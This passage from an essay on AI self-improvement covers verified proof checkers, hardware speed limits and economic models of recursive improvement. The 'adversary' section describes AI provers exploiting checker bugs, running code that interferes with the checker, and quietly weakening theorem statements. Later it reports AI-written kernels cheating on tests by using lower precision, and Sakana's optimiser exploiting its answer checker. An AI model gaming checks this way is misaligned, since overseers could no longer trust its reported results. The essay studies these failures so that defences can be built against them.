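The theorem leaves open whether the original checker is right. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) settles this by using a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700 lines of Lisp at Milawa's core follow that logic, and that Jitawa, a purpose-built system for running Lisp, executes those lines correctly. Together, these results mean that Milawa will never report a false statement as proved, however it uses the rule for replacing its checker. They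 cover the 8,200 lines of machine code in Jitawa as well as the Lisp.

This doesn't contradict Gödel, because HOL4 uses a stronger logic than Milawa's. But people now have to trust HOL4, the model of the processor, and the 200 lines of C that start the program.

### Bugs underneath the proofs

If a self-improving system uses the same proof checker for every new version, a single bug in that checker could let through any number of bad versions. Checkers are small and experts study them closely, so bugs in them are rare. But a checker also depends on other software to run.

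*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of verified code that found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for programs written in Lean. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and had proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any data under one gigabyte. A Claude agent then tried to break the program by running it about 105 million times on deliberately strange inputs. The agent didn't know that the code was verified, because the proofs and documentation had been removed.

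The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but the Lean runtime had one. When a Lean program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites whatever is next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this error, which was in every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

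The agent also made lean-zip crash with a file whose stated size was several exabytes. The fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about.

The runtime is part of the trusted base of every program that Lean compiles, and Lean itself runs on it. The test didn't produce a false theorem that Lean accepted, so it gives no reason to discard existing proofs. But it shows that an elementary mistake can survive for years in code that thousands of careful people rely on.

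### When the prover is an adversary

Proof assistants were designed for people who want to know whether their theorems are true. Someone who hits a bug in the checker by accident will usually notice and report it. An AI system trained or selected to get proofs accepted has no such reason to avoid exploiting one. If finding a valid proof would take a week and finding an exploit takes an hour, a search with a time limit will find the exploit first. Sakana AI's kernel optimiser similarly exploited the code that checked its answers.

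A false proof might get past a checker in several ways. A Lean file can contain programs that Lean runs while it processes the file, so an attacker could write one designed to interfere with the software that checks it. ACL2, a proof assistant used in chip design, lets users run unverified code if they take responsibility for it. Checkers also have bugs. The developers of Agda, another proof assistant, keep a public list of ways to prove a falsehood in it, which at one count had 74 closed entries and 9 open ones.

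A falsehood of this kind is especially useful to an attacker because every statement follows from it, so a system that found one could prove that any program meets any specification.

The usual defence is to have a separate program check the finished proof. This program doesn't run any of the code that produced the proof, so most tricks stop working. Lean's developers now document one such tool, Comparator, which is intended to withstand hostile proofs. It also checks that the theorem is the one the user asked for, so it catches an agent that has quietly weakened the statement.

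Using several checkers by different programmers is better still, since an attacker would need a single bad proof that they all accept. This protects against bugs in the checkers but not against a flaw in the logic or the specification, which they all share. It can also be impractical for long proofs. In 2015 Davis and Myreen reported that methods for exchanging proofs between HOL4 and related systems had difficulty with developments of tens of thousands of lines, and AI agents already write proofs many times longer.

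People can also verify the checker. Davis and Myreen did this for Milawa, and John Harrison had earlier proved the soundness of a model of HOL Light's core, which is only about 400 lines long. Most checkers depend on a runtime far larger than the checker itself. Davis and Myreen put the source code of such runtimes at 15 to 50 megabytes, which is why they wrote Jitawa.

Verifying a checker requires another checker, so at some point people have to trust a program because it is short, many experts have read it, and it has worked for years. I think these reasons are good enough for a checker of a few hundred lines that runs on its own and does nothing else. They are much less convincing for a large proof assistant that also runs code written by the system being checked.

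Keeping the checker fixed also means protecting it from changes to the compiler and chips it depends on, as well as changes to its source code. A system that improves its own compilers and chips may run the checker on them, and a faulty chip could make a correct checker accept a bad proof. Thompson's hidden compiler alteration would have the same effect. The new compiler and chip could have their own proofs, but the old checker must approve those proofs before anything depends on the new compiler or chip, and no proof covers a defect in an individual chip. It is safer to keep the checker on an older computer that the system can't modify, even if checking each proof takes longer.

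## How much speed is there to gain?

A system with a fixed proof checker can keep installing faster versions of itself as long as it finds them. But a chip can only calculate and fetch data so fast. Once a program comes close to those limits, further speedups require a different algorithm or chip.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose a coding agent spends 60% of its time running its language model and 40% waiting for compilers and tests. Making the model 5 times as fast would cut a 100-minute job to 40 + 12 = 52 minutes, so the agent as a whole would be only 1.92 times as fast.

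Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is the general form of this calculation. If a fraction f of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

times as fast. In the example, that is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.12) = 1.92. However fast the model becomes, the agent never gets more than 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast, because the 40 minutes of waiting remain. A second fivefold speedup of the model would save less than 10 minutes.

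The law also explains why AlphaEvolve's kernels, which ran 23% faster, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. That is roughly what we would expect if those kernels took up 5% of the time. To gain much overall, a system has to speed up nearly everything it does, including the parts other than arithmetic. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assigning a training job to random machines in a cluster of 512 GPUs can make it two to three times slower because the network gets congested, which better kernels would not fix.

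### Arithmetic and memory

A kernel has to fetch numbers from memory and calculate with them. A GPU can do both at once, so the running time is at least as long as the slower of the two. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, express the limit like this:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

This is the roofline model, named for the shape of its graph. As a program does more operations per byte, its maximum speed rises and then stays flat.

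*Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one version of Nvidia's H100. Each second, the chip can perform 835 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers and read 3.9 trillion bytes from memory, so it can do about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A kernel that does fewer operations per byte is limited by how fast the chip can read memory. The ratio is lower for ordinary processors, and is 20 in an example from *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026).

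A language model writing a reply to a single user does about one operation per byte it reads from memory. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition. If the model has 8 billion weights, an H100 takes about 4.1 milliseconds per token to read them and about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. One H100 working this way can't produce more than about 240 tokens per second for that user, however good its kernels are, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

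Servers make better use of the chip by handling many requests together, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) shows that the number of operations per byte then equals the number of requests. About 214 requests would keep the memory and the arithmetic circuits equally busy. Handling requests together greatly increases total output, but no single user gets an answer sooner, so an AI system working through one long chain of reasoning would gain nothing.

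Speculative decoding can get past the 240 tokens without changing the model's answers. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping only those it would have produced itself. The chip then reads the large model's weights once for several tokens. A more drastic solution is to build the weights into the circuit, as Taalas did, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them.

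### How much of a chip AI models use

Engineers usually measure training efficiency by model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model requires. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation.) If utilisation is 40%, better code that does the same calculations on the same chip can be at most 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast.

Published figures vary a lot. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40% to 70% for the largest models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises aiming for more than 40%. Some recent measurements are much lower. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 20% over two weeks on a group of large internal clusters at Nvidia, where 35% to 50% would have been healthy. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21%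 for the main part of a training run on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

Some of the high figures may be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues found a training job whose software reported 54% when the true figure was about 26%, because the software overcounted the model's operations. But their 20% average covers only the roughly one-fifth of jobs that reported a figure, and many of those were probably not tuned as carefully as a company's most expensive training run.

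No large training run reaches 100% utilisation, because chips wait for one another and slow down when hot. The cloud company Lambda says in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* that it raised utilisation from a typical 35–45% to above 60% without changing the model. If the practical limit is about 60–70%, a run at 40% could become 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast, and one at 20% could become 3 to 3.5 times as fast.

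Nvidia claims a larger gain. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that training on Nvidia's GB200 systems became four times as efficient after the company used about 1.4 million GPU hours to test possible optimisations. If the calculations stayed the same, the earlier code used at most a quarter of the chip's computing capacity. Lambda and Nvidia both make money from GPUs, so readers would want independent measurements before relying on either figure.

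Utilisation is a less reliable guide to the room for improvement when a model is answering requests. Siavashi and colleagues measured how busy the H100's processing units were during the main matrix products. They were 92% busy on average while the model read new prompts, and 9% while it wrote replies to between one and eight users. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each user supplies only one row per token, so one to eight users fill between 1.6% and 12.5% of a block. Rewriting the kernel doesn't add any rows, so the 9% figure doesn't show that better code could write replies ten times as fast. A high reading can also mislead. With 32 users, the chip appeared to be 72% busy on one model, but half of each block was empty.

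### How close AI-written kernels come

Most tests of AI-written kernels compare them with existing software. Lin and colleagues at Nvidia compared them with the roofline limit instead. They gave AI agents 235 tasks taken from real AI models. The agents' median score was 0.732 on a scale where 0.5 means matching the original PyTorch code and 1 means reaching the limit. A kernel with that score has closed about 63% of the gap between the PyTorch code and the limit.

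A kernel's speedup over PyTorch was almost unrelated to how far it still was from the hardware limit. If the original was very slow, an agent could make it 10 times as fast and still leave it more than 10 times slower than the hardware allowed. The limit may not be fully reachable, though, because it ignores things like heat.

The tests also rejected 14.5% of the agents' submissions as attempts to cheat. The most common trick was to calculate with less precision than the task required. This makes a kernel faster but changes the function it computes, so requiring a proof of bit-for-bit equality would have ruled it out.

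Some kernels have very little speed left to gain. *From 80x to 385x* (2026) describes a kernel that used 14% of the GPU's cache bandwidth in an early version and 77% in the final one. The final version could be made at most about 1.3 times as fast. *Xe-Forge* (2026) used a language model to optimise kernels for Intel GPUs. Most of the kernels that did heavy arithmetic were already near the chip's peak, so the system could improve them further only by finding a way to do less arithmetic.

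A better algorithm can do the same job with much less work. Computing A(Bv) instead of (AB)v, for example, cut a billion multiplications to two million. The roofline limit on running time applies to a particular number of operations, so an algorithm that needs fewer operations lowers the limit. Yampolskiy distinguishes gains like this, which change how running time grows with the size of the problem, from gains that only divide the time by a constant. Doubling the dimensions of the matrices multiplies the slow method's work by eight and the fast method's by four, so the advantage grows with the size of the matrices. Both methods compute the same function in exact arithmetic, so a proof can still cover the change.

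### Eighteen years or an afternoon

The history of compilers suggests that gains from optimisation come slowly. According to Scott's *On Proebsting's Law*, the computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed in 1998 that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 18 to 24 months.

A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), informally tests the claim by compiling the same graphics library with versions of LLVM from 2010 and 2020. Proebsting's law implies that the newer compiler's code should be about 1.5 times as fast. The code was mostly 10% to 20% faster, and the newer compiler took about twice as long to produce it. The test covered only one library, which its programmers had already tuned carefully. A post on Regehr's blog, *Dataflow Analyses and Compiler Optimizations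 that Use Them, for Free*, also calls the law optimistic "if anything". Compilers improving at Proebsting's rate would take about three years to match the 11.7% cut in running time that GPT-6 Astra reached with CompCert4Lean in 24 hours, although CompCert had more room for improvement than LLVM.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) are far more hopeful in *There's plenty of room at the Top*. They argue that better software, algorithms and chip designs can keep computers getting faster as transistors stop shrinking. In their best-known example, careful engineering makes a simple Python program for multiplying two matrices run tens of thousands of times as fast. The table gives timings for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from a teaching version of the example, which *Algorithm Engineering* (Gu) credits to Leiserson's course at MIT.

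| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Python program | 21,042 | |
| The same program in Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times |
| The same program in C | 1,156 | 2.1 times |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 times |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 times |
| Work shared among processor cores | 3.04 | 18 times |
| Work divided into smaller and smaller blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 times |
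| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 times |
| Programmer chooses the vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 times |

A vector instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once. The last version is more than 50,000 times as fast as the first.

The two claims are compatible because Proebsting's law concerns how much a newer compiler speeds up unchanged source code, whereas Leiserson and colleagues compared naive code with expert code. In the table, the two steps that rely on the compiler together make the program only about 6 times as fast. People achieved the rest of the speedup by choosing another language, reordering the work and dividing it up.

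The possible speedup depends just as much on the starting point. The last version runs at about 42% of the processor's peak speed, so it could become at most 2.4 times faster. Intel's own matrix library does the same job in 0.41 seconds, so a programmer who had used it from the beginning would have gained almost nothing from these optimizations.

AI models already use libraries of that quality for most of their heavy arithmetic, so we shouldn't expect an AI system to make its own kernels 50,000 times as fast. Large gains are more likely in code that nobody has tuned, such as a researcher's script for one experiment, or the slow training code that Claude made 52 times as fast. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* warns in its abstract that future gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

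### Better chips

When code runs close to the chip's limit, the next step is a better chip. Specialised circuits have already brought a large gain. Pedersen and colleagues report that each of the H100's processing units performs 256 operations per clock tick with its general-purpose circuits and 4,096 with its tensor cores, which only multiply and add small matrices. That is 16 times as many, although on 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Nvidia introduced tensor cores with its V100, which could do 125 trillion such operations per second. The fastest version of the H100 can do 989 trillion.

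But chip designers can switch from general-purpose circuits to matrix circuits only once. They can still add transistors, specialise the chip for one model, or use less precise numbers, which changes the answers. Faster arithmetic also doesn't help a program that is waiting for memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 trillion bytes per second on the H100 to 8 trillion on its successor, the B200. For a single user whose replies are limited by memory bandwidth, the B200 is therefore at most about 2.4 times as fast as the H100.

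In the long run, energy limits speed, because a chip can get rid of only so much heat and a data centre can draw only so much power. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient conventional chips could become, by adding the energy needed to switch the transistors for one operation to the energy needed to send signals along the wires. In this model, chips could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2023. For 16-bit arithmetic, the middle estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. GPU efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take about 20 years.

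The estimate is rough. For example, Ho and colleagues assume that one operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. A more efficient chip can run more circuits at the same time on the same power, but this speeds up a single program only if the program can use them all.

Different technology could go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, a computer could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly 3 million times as many as today's chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle do better. Nobody knows how to build a practical AI chip that comes near these figures.

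### Jobs that have no fastest program

One might expect every job to have a fastest possible program, even if nobody has found it. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that this is false. By his speedup theorem, there is a function f such that for every program that computes f, another program also computes it and satisfies

new time ≤ log₂(old time)

on all but a finite number of inputs. Where the old program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the new one takes at most 1,000. The theorem applies to the new program as well, so there is always a faster one.

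Blum defined f one input at a time, using a list of all possible programs, P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. For input x, his construction runs the programs up to Pₓ, each with a time limit that is much stricter for programs further down the list. It finds the first program still on the list that finishes in time, chooses a value for f(x) that differs from that program's answer, and crosses the program off. Every crossed-off program therefore gets at least one value of f wrong, so a program that computes f is never crossed off and must exceed its time limit on nearly every input.

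Calculating f(x) this way is slow, mainly because the early programs have such high limits. Suppose a programmer somehow knew which of the first 1,000 programs would ever be crossed off, and at which inputs. A new version could store these facts in a table and skip running those programs. A table covering the first million programs would make it much faster again, and a longer table is always possible.

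The theorem proves that the faster programs exist, but it gives no method for writing these tables and so no way to find the programs. If P₇ is still on the list after a billion inputs, it might get crossed off at the next one or stay there for ever, and no program can determine which in every such case.

Blum's result is consistent with Hutter's guarantee of coming within a factor of five, because that guarantee compares his algorithm only with programs whose correctness and time limits can be proved. At least some of Blum's faster programs must lack such proofs, so a system that required them could never adopt those programs.

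Blum's theorem has little practical importance for a language model. A model accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so it has finitely many possible inputs. The theorem allows the speedup to fail on finitely many inputs, which might include every prompt the model can accept.

A related result, jokingly called the full-employment theorem for compiler writers, is that no compiler can always produce the smallest possible version of a program. Such a compiler would reduce any program that runs forever without input or output to a single instruction that jumps back to itself. We could then find out whether any program without input or output ever stops by compiling it and checking whether the result is that instruction. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

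It follows that every correct compiler produces larger code than necessary for at least one program. Someone could always improve the compiler by adding a special rule for that program. An AI system working on compilers would never run out of improvements of this kind, but they might not help with any program people actually use.

### Better ways to learn

Improved learning algorithms have a different limit, because they don't have to preserve the function. Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about 10¹² times as efficient. The estimate assumes that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, and that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the operations were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, since people spend little of their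 lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn.

Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the comparison with the brain is especially uncertain. But learning algorithms could certainly gain from changes that a function-preserving speedup must exclude. The roofline model gives an upper limit on how fast a chip can carry out a given calculation. A better learning algorithm replaces that calculation with a different one that needs fewer examples or steps to reach the same level of ability.

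Developers may describe both kinds of gain the same way. Suppose one team doubles the speed of its training kernels without changing any bit of their output, and another finds a training method that reaches the same test score in half as many steps. Both can say they have made training twice as efficient, but the first team will get exactly the model it would have had anyway, and can prove it. The second will get a model with different weights, which may answer any given question differently.

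## How quickly could the loop compound?

Each speedup makes the next one a little easier to find, because a faster system can search in less time. How quickly the speedups compound depends on how much faster extra searching makes the system and how long each round takes.

### A small model of the loop

Imagine a compiler that spends ten minutes per round searching for a faster version of itself, like the one Chlipala proposed. Suppose that doubling the amount of search always makes the result 10% faster. (The 10% is an invented figure, for illustration only.)

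The first gain makes the compiler 1.1 times as fast, so it can try 10% more candidates in the next ten minutes. That is only about a seventh of a doubling, and it adds about 1.3% to the speed. The next round adds about 0.2%. The compiler's speed relative to the original rises from 1.1 to 1.1145, 1.1165 and 1.1168, then levels off at a total gain of about 11.7%.

Let a be the number of times the speed doubles when the search doubles once. Each round then gives

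new speed = 1.1 × (old speed)ᵃ

and the speed settles at 1.1 to the power 1 ÷ (1 − a), as long as a is below 1. In the example, a is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14. The outcome changes a great deal as a approaches 1.

| Doubling the search makes the code faster by | a | A first gain of 10% grows to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 11.7% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 263% |
| 100% | 1 | no limit |

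If doubling the search exactly doubles the speed, every round makes the compiler another 10% faster. If it more than doubles the speed, the gains grow each round, and if it less than doubles the speed, they shrink toward zero. An ordinary compiler doesn't search, so its a is 0 and recompiling adds nothing after the first gain, as in the fixed-point argument.

Real feedback is probably weaker than this. Some of the search time is spent on work that the new code doesn't speed up, and by Amdahl's law that work soon takes up most of the time. Sometimes there is no feedback. When GPT-6 Astra improved CompCert4Lean, it didn't make itself faster, because Astra runs on AI chips and CompCert doesn't produce code for them.

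### From searching to research

The compiler in this model starts its search from scratch each round. Researchers, however, build on what they already know, so economists relate progress to all the research done so far. They use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Efficiency here usually means how little computation it takes to train an AI model to a given score. Many of the gains come from new training methods or better data, so estimates of r mostly concern capability-changing successors.

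Suppose AI systems do all the research, and work twice as fast whenever efficiency doubles. If r is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling needs four times as much new research as the one before. The systems do that research twice as fast, so it takes them twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next few go like this:

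| r | Months for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1. With an r of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and no real system could sustain it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect obstacles to slow this growth into an S-curve long before that point. They add that nobody knows when those obstacles would begin to matter for AI research.

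Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that r is probably above 1. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The price of running a model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of that. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency in both training and running doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than the number of researchers has grown. If r is above 1, AI systems that could do all the research might produce far more capable successors within months, even on a fixed stock of chips.

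Their evidence is less encouraging for speedups that a proof could cover. They cite a study of algorithms in general, where a better algorithm solves the same problem with less work. For large problems, about a quarter of algorithm families doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average over several decades, while close to half hardly improved.

Measuring r is also hard. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates gave a good deal of probability to values above 1, but the ranges were wide and extended below 1. They point out that the data on research effort and its results are poor, which also makes forecasts based on such estimates less reliable. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden,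 2025) objected that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five AI company employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence.

### If the chips stay the same

AI research needs ideas, but it also needs chips to run experiments. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never reached the public, and only about 10% to the final training of its products.

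Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles the amount of research, but doubling only one multiplies it by about 1.4. If better software speeds up the thinking but leaves the number of experiments unchanged, each doubling of efficiency produces only half a doubling of research, so the loop needs an r above 2 to accelerate. If every new idea needs its own experiment, extra thinking may add nothing.

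Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of experiments, the threshold would return to 1. That depends on how large the experiments have to be. An idea that researchers can test on a small model takes less compute to test every year. But if they have to test it at nearly the size of the largest models, and those models keep growing, the larger experiments use up the compute that better software saves.

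Existing evidence doesn't settle how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

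Holding the hardware fixed would also remove much of what drives progress now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, from hardware and software combined, grows about tenfold a year. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold, and software efficiency triples. Without the first two, software would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as it does today just to maintain the current pace.

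### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, used data to study whether AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee a speedup, because new ideas might get harder and harder to find.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes as follows:

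1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is about 1.
2. Each doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, a rise of 4.5 points must therefore double the amount of research. That requires about 15% more research per point.

One estimate of how much AI speeds up research compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point. A rise of 4.5 points would then multiply research by about 1.5, well short of the required 2.

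The true figure is probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to tasks that people do, which are only part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the recent figure to be higher and write that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

Even below the threshold, a loop of this strength would, by the same equations, eventually make progress about twice as fast as it would be without feedback. The rate would then stay at that level. An outside observer would see a clear acceleration and might easily mistake it for the start of a runaway.

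The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold in their formula falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. Another estimate, of 2.5 times a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. In a note published by METR (2026), where two members of the team work, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It seems that nobody has shown that the loop is self-sustaining, and that the data are too poor to show that it isn't.

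The AI companies' own reports describe large gains on particular tasks. Anthropic says its engineers wrote code by hand in 2021, later copied short snippets from chatbots, and then began using agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But merging eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean making eight times as much progress, and none of these figures shows a sustained doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve.

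Other reports measure only the inputs to research. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Both increases suggest that researchers find the agents useful, but they also count as research effort, so they lower the estimate of r unless progress speeds up to match.

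Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and after that the harvest depends on who can reach the high ones. Cunningham and Shetty expect something similar in AI research, with "growth spurts" in whatever agents can improve. Their example is kernel efficiency, which can at most double once it reaches 50%. Better training methods have a higher ceiling. So the speedups that come closest to having a proof, such as faster kernels, are also likely to run out first.

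*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches much the same threshold differently, using a ratio like the reproduction number in epidemiology. The ratio is the amount by which an improvement raises later research productivity, divided by the amount by which it makes further progress harder. Suppose an improvement raises productivity by 10% and makes the next steps 8% harder. The ratio is then 1.25, which is above 1, so small gains grow. If slow reviews and failed tests let only 70% of the benefit through, the ratio falls to 0.875, which is below 1, and the gains die away.

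A company that buys twice as many chips may improve its models faster without changing this number, so rapid progress alone doesn't indicate a runaway loop. Slow progress doesn't rule one out either, because a loop just above the threshold grows slowly at first. Burtsev also shows that several companies could form a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them has one alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.6 units there and 0.5 at its rival, through published papers or shared tools. Each company's gains would fade if it worked alone, but together they produce 1.1 units for every unit they start with.

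### How long a round takes

So far the calculations have ignored the time it takes to build things. Suppose a chip takes 30 days to design, 10 to prove correct and 60 to manufacture. These times are again invented. An AI system that speeds up the design shortens the cycle as follows:

| | Design | Proof | Manufacture | Whole cycle | Cycles per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 days | 10 days | 60 days | 100 days | 3.7 |
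| Design ten times as fast | 3 days | 10 days | 60 days | 73 days | 5 |
| Design and proof instantaneous | 0 | 0 | 60 days | 60 days | 6.1 |

If each new chip is 20% faster than the last, a year of 100-day cycles makes the chips about 1.9 times as fast, and a year of 60-day cycles makes them about 3 times as fast. An infinitely fast designer therefore gains less than a company might hope, unless it also designs better chips.

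Real manufacturing can take much longer. Hickey and his agents spent 35 days on their project, and the manufacturer estimated delivery 275 days after they submitted the design, so manufacturing and delivery would take up 89% of the cycle. Hickey's shared production run is cheap and may be slower than a commercial one. OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño took nine months to reach tape-out, and the factory still had to make the chip.

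Software can be changed far more quickly than a successor can be trained. In its Lean campaign with CompCert4Lean, GPT-6 Astra completed a full build about every 14 minutes of working time and could try its next idea immediately after each one. Eth and Davidson say that training each new generation could take months, and they consider this one of the two main obstacles to their scenario.

If each round of improvements halves the computation needed for training, each run can take half as long as the one before. A first run of 90 days would lead to runs of 45 days, then 22.5, and so on, and the whole series would take less than 180 days. But if developers use the saved computation to train larger models instead of finishing sooner, every run still takes 90 days.

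Burtsev calculates that when research is very fast, an extra gain can grow at most by the reproduction number in each cycle, however many researchers or chips a company adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain could grow about 12-fold in a year of 60-day cycles, but only about 1.7-fold with Hickey's 275-day wait. For software that changes every day, the formula gives an absurdly large number, so good ideas would run out long before the end of the year.

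Chips are therefore a slow route to self-improvement, though they may allow larger gains eventually. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps make more chips. The case for the two hardware loops is that they relieve the shortage of computing power that may hold back the software loop, and that hardware and software gains multiply. For example, a chip twice as fast running software twice as efficient does four times as much work in the same time.

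Money can speed up the hardware loops even without better designs. If more capable AI brings in more revenue, companies can spend it on chips to train still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. This growth depends on factories, power and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

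Forecasts of the pace differ partly because forecasters were answering different questions. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. The survey estimates and Clark's could both be right, because such a system might take as long to build each successor as people do now.

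### When a proof saves time

A proof takes time, but it can still speed up the loop by preventing longer delays. In the invented chip example, a proof adds ten days to each cycle, while a serious bug in a finished chip adds another 60 days of manufacturing, plus the time needed to fix the design. The proof therefore saves time on average if it prevents a second manufacturing run in more than one cycle in six. By the Siemens figures, critical bugs reach the first chips in most projects, so a proof that covered most of the design would easily save more time than it took.

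A slow proof is harder to justify for code, where bugs are much quicker to fix. Few people would spend ten days proving a GPU kernel correct if they expected to replace it next week. The proof has to be nearly automatic, as in Rinard's Axon compiler, where a verified checker examines each result.

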